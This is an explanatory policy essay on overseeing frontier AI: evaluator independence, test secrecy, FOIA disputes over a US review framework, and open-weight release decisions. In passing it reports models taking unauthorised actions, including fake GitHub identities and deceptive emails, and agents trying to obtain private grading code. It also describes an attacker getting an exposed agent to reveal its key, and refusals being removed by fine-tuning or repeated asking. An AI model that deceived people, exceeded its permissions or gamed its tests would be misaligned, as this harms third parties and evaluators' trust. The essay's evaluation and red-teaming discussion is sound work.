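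A government could also demand the material. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would then see the evidence without relying on METR, though they would need technical staff to interpret it and secure systems to store it. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a company prove some claims without showing anyone the evidence, but a judgement about what several ambiguous metrics mean is hard to prove that way.

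### Whether METR is independent enough

Private review of the evidence works only if the reviewer is independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. The essay responds to Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR at any time.

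Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, with about 35 employees by the figure Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands.

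The third objection is about money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts their tokens, which Gyges points out are the main product those companies sell. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, including $10 million that reached METR through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND understood from the start that METR would receive the $10 million, but admits having no proof.

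METR's answer to concerns about financial conflicts of interest is partly convincing. It says that it is funded by donations and that its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. METR's *Updates* record that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably pay its staff for some time if every AI company stopped working with it. But a conflict remains if donors own shares in the company under review, and money cannot replace access to unreleased models or internal data.

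METR's published findings are better evidence of its independence than its finances are. It judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold that it had publicly reported being below. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish either finding. But readers can't tell whether METR left out other criticisms.

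METR disclosed in its account of the spring pilot that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced both the design of the exercise and its later decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and omitting weak claims is ordinary good practice. But an evaluator with a legal right to return next year would have less reason to consider its relationship with the company when deciding which claims are weak.

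Gyges is therefore right that METR cannot do the job of a bank supervisor, but its work can still be useful as a check. The November assessment gave the public an estimate that differed in emphasis from the company's own, with a range and an account of what was missing. Examining that one question at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, which supports Gyges's point about staffing. The six people now at Anthropic could do more, but they could not watch everything that thousands of employees do.

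Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team now works at Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, so it depends on the company operationally in at least that respect. Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, will solve part of the problem because developers will have to have an auditor. But developers will still choose and pay their auditors, and a ban on financial interests doesn't prevent friendships between auditors and a developer's staff.

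### The evaluator as a target for attackers

When a developer shares secrets with an outside evaluator, someone could steal them from the evaluator too. METR sorts the company data it handles into four categories, from least to most sensitive: published data; unpublished results and access keys for public models; results and keys for private models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards; and business secrets such as model architectures, training processes and release dates. On August 31, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents that tested how well it keeps these categories apart.

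The first incident began in March with a researcher who had no access to the two most sensitive categories. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to require a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written application disabled the login without warning and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent to reveal its access key. The attacker then used the key to run public models for three weeks, using up credits worth about $600,000.

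METR was slow to notice for reasons that would apply to many evaluators. Its tests regularly use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange errors, so the extra activity did not stand out. The developer had also provided the credits for free, and the key had no spending limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss. The figure still gives some idea of what free tokens can be worth, which strengthens Gyges's objection to treating them as different from money.

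The second incident was potentially worse. In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. In the same period, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. A bug allowed outsiders to reach unpublished data, and METR had mistakenly stored some sensitive model data there.

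An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had probed the same part of the website in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. METR had taken the faulty service offline after the tip-off, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It believes it lost nothing sensitive in either incident, though this was partly luck in the second.

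The two incidents tested different protections. In March, limiting each person's access worked because the careless researcher had no access to important secrets. In May, the data was sorted incorrectly. METR (2026) had described six levels of confidentiality in February, but such rules protect a file only if someone puts it in the right place. The strictest level restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

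METR responded by hiring a security lead, isolating its public websites from its internal systems, adding alerts for unusual use of access keys and paying consultants to attack its defences. A developer could reasonably ask for these measures in a contract. The contract should also require the evaluator to report a breach promptly, as METR did in March, and to delete material it no longer needs. In return, the evaluator should insist on the right to tell the public about a breach. METR showed its account to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes in response.

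Working on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team now does at Anthropic, avoids many of these risks because fewer secrets have to leave the building. It would also make adding a second evaluator safer, since that evaluator would otherwise be one more target. But a company can often read what people type on its machines, and an evaluator needs privacy to draft criticism of its host. The contract should therefore either bar Anthropic from reading METR's notes and drafts or let METR write them on its own computers, leaving out the most sensitive figures.

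## Deciding how much of a safety test to publish

The public can rarely repeat a developer's tests for dangerous abilities and compare the scores, because the people who write the questions usually keep them secret. An outside evaluator's judgement therefore matters more. The US government went further in 2026 and kept its rules for reviewing frontier models secret.

### Two reasons to keep questions secret

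One reason to withhold test questions is contamination. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which may include published questions, so a model may later recall the answers instead of working them out.

Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous, depending on the test. On a test of dangerous knowledge, it inflates the score, so the developer may take unnecessary precautions. On a test of safeguards, it hides failures. Suppose the invented company checks its poison filter with 500 dangerous requests and publishes them. If the requests get into the filter's training data, the filter may learn to block those 500 but still let through differently worded ones. The company would then publish a failure rate that makes the filter look better than it is.

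The other reason is that the test may be hazardous. To find out whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, an evaluator needs questions, correct answers and often a marking scheme that lists the necessary steps. A criminal could use the marking scheme as instructions. Cyber tests raise the same problem when the answer key contains a working attack on real software.

Evaluators should say whether they are withholding material to prevent contamination or misuse, because the two reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Evaluators can replace a contaminated test, but they can't take back a method for growing a virus once it is published. An evaluator that fears only contamination has no good reason to withhold questions from a test it no longer uses, and neither reason justifies withholding the overall score.

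### Ways to protect a test, and what they cost

A **held-out question set** is one that its creators keep private so that models are less likely to memorise it. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular public test of school arithmetic, and kept them off the web. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of memorisation.

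An evaluator can get a similar check by publishing half its questions and comparing a model's scores on the two halves. Both halves need to be large. If a model scores around 80% on 100 public and 100 private questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points. With 1,000 questions in each half, a gap of more than about 3.5 points would be suspicious.

The drawback is that only the holder can run the private half, and readers need to know who else has seen it. In January 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a held-out set. Anyone who tests a model on the developer's servers also has to send the questions there. The model itself may threaten the test's secrecy, since OpenAI's agents tried to obtain private grading code in July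 2026.

A **marker string**, often called a canary, is a long random sequence of characters that authors put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. Outsiders can give a model the beginning of the string and see whether it produces the rest, which it has essentially no chance of doing by guessing.

Marker strings don't make a test harder to reproduce, but they depend on honest developers and careful copying. If somebody pastes the questions into a forum without the string, neither check will detect the copy. A model that completes the string may also have been trained on a web page that quoted it without any of the questions. Searching training data for the test's own text worked for OpenAI in 2023, when it found parts of BIG-bench, a public test collection, in GPT-4's training data and left that test out of its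 results.

Publishing **scores without items** protects against contamination and hazard. SecureBio and its partners did this in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. They described how they wrote the questions but did not put the full set on the web. They reported that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

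Outsiders therefore can't check the answer key. An expert average of 22% could mean that the questions are very hard or that some official answers are disputable. Publishing a substitute test partly solves this problem. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, released in 2024, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about topics closely related to dangerous knowledge. Its developers removed the most sensitive material. Anybody can run it, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help build a weapon.

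Evaluators can also publish their methods. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what people can do. Guidance like this lets outsiders criticise a test's design without seeing its questions.

With **delayed release**, the authors publish the questions once they no longer need them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, promised to release their arithmetic problems later. Delay works well against contamination, and it works for cyber tests if users have installed a fix before the release. But a dangerous biological method may never become safe to publish. Delay also makes the original test harder to repeat, because the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

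| Tool | Against contamination | Against hazard | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Yes, until they leak | Yes, until they leak | Only the holder can repeat the test |
| Marker strings | Partly | No | None |
| Scores without items | Yes | Yes | Nobody outside can check the questions or answers |
| Delayed release | Yes, until release | Only if the danger passes | Others must wait, and the model may be gone |

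### What Anthropic and the UK institute published

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another could also use the model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a list of the necessary steps.

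Anthropic published the design, the average scores and the margins of error, but withheld the plans and the detailed marking scheme. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of about 2.5 times.

Readers can check the arithmetic and see how uncertain the uplift is. If the two scores were at opposite ends of their margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12). But readers can't check whether the marking scheme gave weight to the right steps, and a plan that scored 63% might still lack an essential step.

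The outside check mattered less here because Anthropic drew the cautious conclusion. It said it could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections, and released the model with them. If Anthropic had used the same figures to argue that the model was safe, readers would have had good reason to demand more evidence. Anthropic could, for example, let the UK's AI Security Institute regrade a sample of the plans and publish how often its grades agreed with Anthropic's, which would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

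The institute has become more open. When it first published results, in May 2024, it reported that several models had performed about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. It referred to the models by colour names, so readers could not tell which products it had tested.

By the summer of 2026, the institute was naming the models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays its account of cyber tests in which models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute listed the kinds of behaviour, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents.

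It also disclosed that it had given the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. Without those facts, readers might have assumed that the models ordinary users have access to behaved the same way.

Outsiders could check part of this account because the models acted on somebody else's system. GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service. The count of 19 is harder to verify because it depends on where one action ends and the next begins. Only someone with the logs could recount. Publishing the logs in full could expose the people the models tried to deceive, who never agreed to take part in a test.

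### A testing framework that the public may not read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes two parts of the order in its *Complaint* (2026). One requires a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other requires a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such a model before selected "trusted partners" get early access. The order does not designate the access framework as classified.

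Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and went over it with companies at the White House on August 4. The administration would show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order did not require publication.

Some of the contents leaked anyway. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It excludes open models and does not clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them.

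Government test results may also have become harder to see. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials had told CAISI, the main US government body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI had published more than 40. Even if officials gave that instruction, it did not end all of CAISI's publications, because NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August.

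### What Protect Democracy asked for and received

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency must give a record to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions covers it. If only parts of the record are exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. Since 2016, an agency can withhold exempt material only if it foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify withholding the material, and the judge can read the records in private.

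Protect Democracy asked for the framework's complete text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated August 7. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and what legal authority the government relied on. The group sued four agencies on September 1 and asked the court to speed up the process.

The government produced 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the substance redacted. The pages revealed little more than that two officials had taken part in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

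The two sides then narrowed the request. On October 30 the government nevertheless refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement in September, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did supply a Vaughn index, a list of withheld records with the reasons for withholding each one, which takes its name from a 1973 court case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

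| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice.

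The index works like the redaction labels on a company's safety report. The public learned the framework's title, date and length from it. The index lists no record of the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

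### Whether the exemptions fit the records

The government's claim that the framework is classified looks like its weakest. On August 3 an unnamed White House official reportedly said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) relies on this remark and on the fact that officials had shown the framework to private companies.

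Neither point settles the matter. An anonymous remark to reporters isn't a formal decision about a document, and classification rules let the government classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official reviews that record. A judge would want to know when officials classified the framework and whether everyone who read it on August 4 had a security clearance. If company staff without clearances saw the full text, the government would struggle to argue that it was classified at the time.

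The government could also lose on Exemption 5. The exemption's protection for internal deliberations generally ends when an agency adopts a policy, since courts do not let agencies apply secret law. Showing the framework to companies also makes it look less like an internal document. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, so the outcome may depend on who wrote the framework and for whom.

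Exemption 3 is a puzzling basis for withholding this record, because the 2015 statute protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and the government wrote the framework. The framework may contain something a company supplied, but the government would still have to explain why it couldn't cut those passages and release the rest.

The government's claims are stronger for the other records. Exemption 5 ordinarily protects drafts and legal advice. That makes it harder to learn the legal basis of the review, because the government cites only the draft order on that question. For the 28 messages, the government argues that it derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. This supports removing the partners' names, but it is a poor reason to withhold all 46 pages unless the messages contain little else.

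### Arguments over secret rules

The White House declined to explain its decision to Axios, so the case for secrecy has to be inferred largely from the order and the exemptions. The best argument is for withholding the names of the trusted partners. Attackers looking for an unreleased model that is good at hacking would like a list of the organisations that have it, some of which will have weaker security than the developer. Publishing the names may also reveal a developer's customers to its competitors.

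A second argument is that developers who know the thresholds could train a model to score just below them. This is a good reason to classify the benchmarks, as the order does, but a weaker reason to hide the rest of the framework, because the government has already briefed the developers best placed to exploit it. Participation is also voluntary, so developers can avoid review by declining.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who disagree on much else. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, objected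 that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't ensure that those companies protect the public.

Their objections come down to who is unable to act without the text:

- Smaller developers don't know whether the framework could ever cover their models. Some that release open models fear that customers will prefer closed ones that look "government-approved".
- Outside evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for failures like the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the detailed public accounts of that incident by OpenAI and METR.
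- Courts and legislators can't easily judge a programme whose terms and legal basis they haven't seen. The government could brief Congress in confidence, but state legislators, who are writing AI rules of their own, would still be left out.
- Other governments don't know where they stand. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect testing by bodies such as the UK institute.

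Protect Democracy also worries about favouritism, since officials who choose trusted partners by undisclosed criteria could reward their friends. It has shown no evidence that they have, but the structure of the review makes the worry reasonable. FAS, a science policy organisation, points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

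A comparison with banking suggests a compromise. *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that people outside a bank need to know how regulators define violations. That is right, and US bank regulators do publish their rules, but they keep the ratings they give individual banks confidential. The government could likewise publish the framework's procedures, definitions and criteria for choosing partners. It could keep the benchmarks classified and the partners' names confidential, at least until the developer releases the model to everyone.

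A right to information is of limited use to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model if the information arrives after the model has left the market. The refusal came 84 days after the request, which is quick for FOIA, but developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

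### How the law ranks the demands in other countries

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency can withhold a record, however much the public would gain from it, if the agency shows that the record is properly classified or contains a trade secret and that release would foreseeably harm the protected interest. Agencies weigh the public interest in disclosure only when the objection is personal privacy.

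Under many exemptions in the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority must still disclose information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater than the public interest in disclosing it. A requester who disagrees with the authority's decision can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU institutions must release documents that would harm commercial interests if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but the exception for public security has no such override.

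| Objection | United States | United Kingdom | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | No public-interest override | Weighed, except for information from or about the security services | No public-interest override |
| Trade secrets and commercial interests | No public-interest override | Weighed, but information received in confidence has its own exemption | Disclosure if there is an overriding public interest |
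| Personal privacy | Weighed | Mostly decided under data protection law | Decided under data protection law |

Under the British exception for the security services, a framework like the American one would be absolutely exempt from disclosure if GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had supplied it. If the UK government department that contains the AI Security Institute had written it instead, officials would have to weigh the public's interest in reading the rules against the danger to national security. A government that wanted to keep its testing rules secret would therefore have a reason to let an intelligence agency write them.

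## Deciding whether to release model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can keep a copy and repeat safety tests on it for years, which they can rarely do with a model that only the developer runs. But the developer can't recall those copies, whatever it later learns about the model.

### What outsiders gain and the developer gives up

People who have a model's weights can run and alter it on their own computers and study how it works inside. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the provider cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model its users depend on, and that some safety research needs the weights. Rebuilding the model from scratch would still require the training data, the code and a large computing budget.

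A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, close accounts, improve its filters and take the model offline. It loses these options when it releases the weights. The invented company's poison filter is a separate program on the company's servers, so it would not come with the weights. The company could train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

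Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without text on biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them that material. The models could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. According to the same article, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, while Anthropic's Amodei is more cautious. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

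### Privacy on the user's computer and inside the weights

Open weights can protect privacy better than any company's promise. If the parent in the invented case had asked a model running on a home computer about the swallowed poison, no company would have a record of the conversation to read, lose or hand to the police. The parent would lose this benefit by using an open model through a hosting company, which would receive the conversation just as the developer of a closed model would.

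The weights can also contain personal data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2 word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some passages had appeared in only one training document. If the invented company had trained its model on user conversations, a stranger with the weights might be able to recover part of the parent's.

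The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considered when this makes a model subject to the GDPR. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous because it stores numbers instead of records. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into training, both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

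- that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that somebody could obtain it, intentionally or not, by asking the model questions.

The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It decides case by case and should normally expect to evaluate the model thoroughly. A model built to imitate one person's voice from recordings fails automatically, because its purpose is to reproduce information about that person.

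This test is harder to pass for open weights. The EDPB notes that an authority may reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. A hosted model's filter might stop it from giving out somebody's phone number, but a person with the weights can run the model without the filter. The developer therefore needs to test before release whether personal data can be extracted from the weights alone. If the developer finds a problem later, it can correct its own copy but not the copies other people hold, so a person who wins an order to erase their data may benefit little.

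The GDPR does not apply to the operation of a truly anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law in training it. If the model still contains personal data, another company that deploys it should check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous, and authorities have good reason to ask for test results that support the claim.

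Two later rulings are relevant, though neither applied the EDPB's test to a language model. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal data for the organisation that can decode it but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. By analogy, the same weights might be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. This distinction probably does little to support a public release, since the recipients include the people best able to extract data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models counted as copies under copyright law. That case did not concern privacy, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that weights are only statistics.

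### Testing the model that an attacker would make

A developer can take the release decision in three steps, of which the first two apply to each dangerous ability it worries about:

1. Fine-tune the model to misbehave. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Testing only the released version would measure its refusals, which an attacker can remove.
2. Compare the result with what people can already get, both from other open models and from closed ones.
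3. Choose between releasing the weights now, releasing them in stages, and offering only hosted access.

The best-documented example of the first two steps is OpenAI's release of two open-weight models in August 2025, the larger of which was gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

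Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI played the attacker. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the answers its trainer wants, in three ways:

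- To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities.
- In biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they had o3 insert errors into real ones as practice material.
- In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, with a command line and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

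In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with browsing. It was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, though on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

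The cyber training achieved little. The model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone with plenty of time to search public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

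OpenAI considered o3 to be below its High capability threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was too. The company released the original model's weights. It withheld the fine-tuned version and described the attack only in general terms, which is a sensible way to disclose such a test.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and acknowledged that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. This possible underestimate mattered more in biology, where there was almost no gap between the fine-tuned model and o3 in the tests with SecureBio. In cybersecurity, the model was so far from completing a realistic attack that a moderate underestimate would not have changed the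 decision.

### What developers released in 2026

The comparison with o3 is not useful for deciding on a release today. Results on ExploitBench show that open models have since become capable of attacks that gpt-oss could not attempt. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

| Model and developer | How the weights came out in 2026 | ExploitBench score |
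|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | With the launch on June 16 | 24% |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Planned for 11 days after the hosted launch on July 16 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Two weeks after the announcement on August 14 | 54.4%, by Z.ai's own test |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, before the planned release of the model's weights. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program on ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But in one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it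 from attempting any of these tasks.

The outside test rightly came before the release, which cannot be undone. But the testers had no power to delay it, and four days would have left Moonshot AI little time to act on a worse result.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai used the two-week delay for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

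The delay seems to have achieved less than Z.ai hoped. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who runs the weights can leave those systems out. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. Other testers also found it unusually capable for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

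A staged release helps most when defenders use the time to fix the flaws the model can exploit. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its partners had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 major software projects. Most users of that software are unlikely to have installed fixes two weeks later. Z.ai could have waited until the software's owners had fixed a set share of the serious flaws, with a deadline so that a slow owner couldn't block the release forever.

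DeepSeek briefly published a more systematic approach on December 3. Under its policy, approval to host a model does not count as approval to release the weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek would test every candidate for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), describes three levels, which apply separately to each area:

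| Level | How the model compares | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the leading models | An analysis of whether the model comes near a "red line", an unacceptable risk |
| L3 | At or above the leading models | The analysis must show an ample safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

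刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that an internal ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve the release from L2 upward. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and teams, although it may invite outside experts. The public would not necessarily see the recorded safety margin. By December 4 the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it should not be treated as a commitment until the company republishes it.

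### How the law treats open weights

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer need not prepare the usual technical documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on its model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption treats openness as a partial substitute for documentation, which is only partly right, since weights don't reveal how the developer tested for danger.

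The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers may publish the weights of these models, but they must assess and reduce severe risks whether or not they do.

The American state laws address theft. A thief who posts stolen weights online releases them as irreversibly as a developer would, but without the pre-release tests. California requires large frontier developers to have and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect "unreleased" weights from unauthorised copying or alteration. New York and Illinois adopted similar requirements. These laws set no minimum level of security, and because they protect only unreleased weights, they do not prevent a developer from publishing them.

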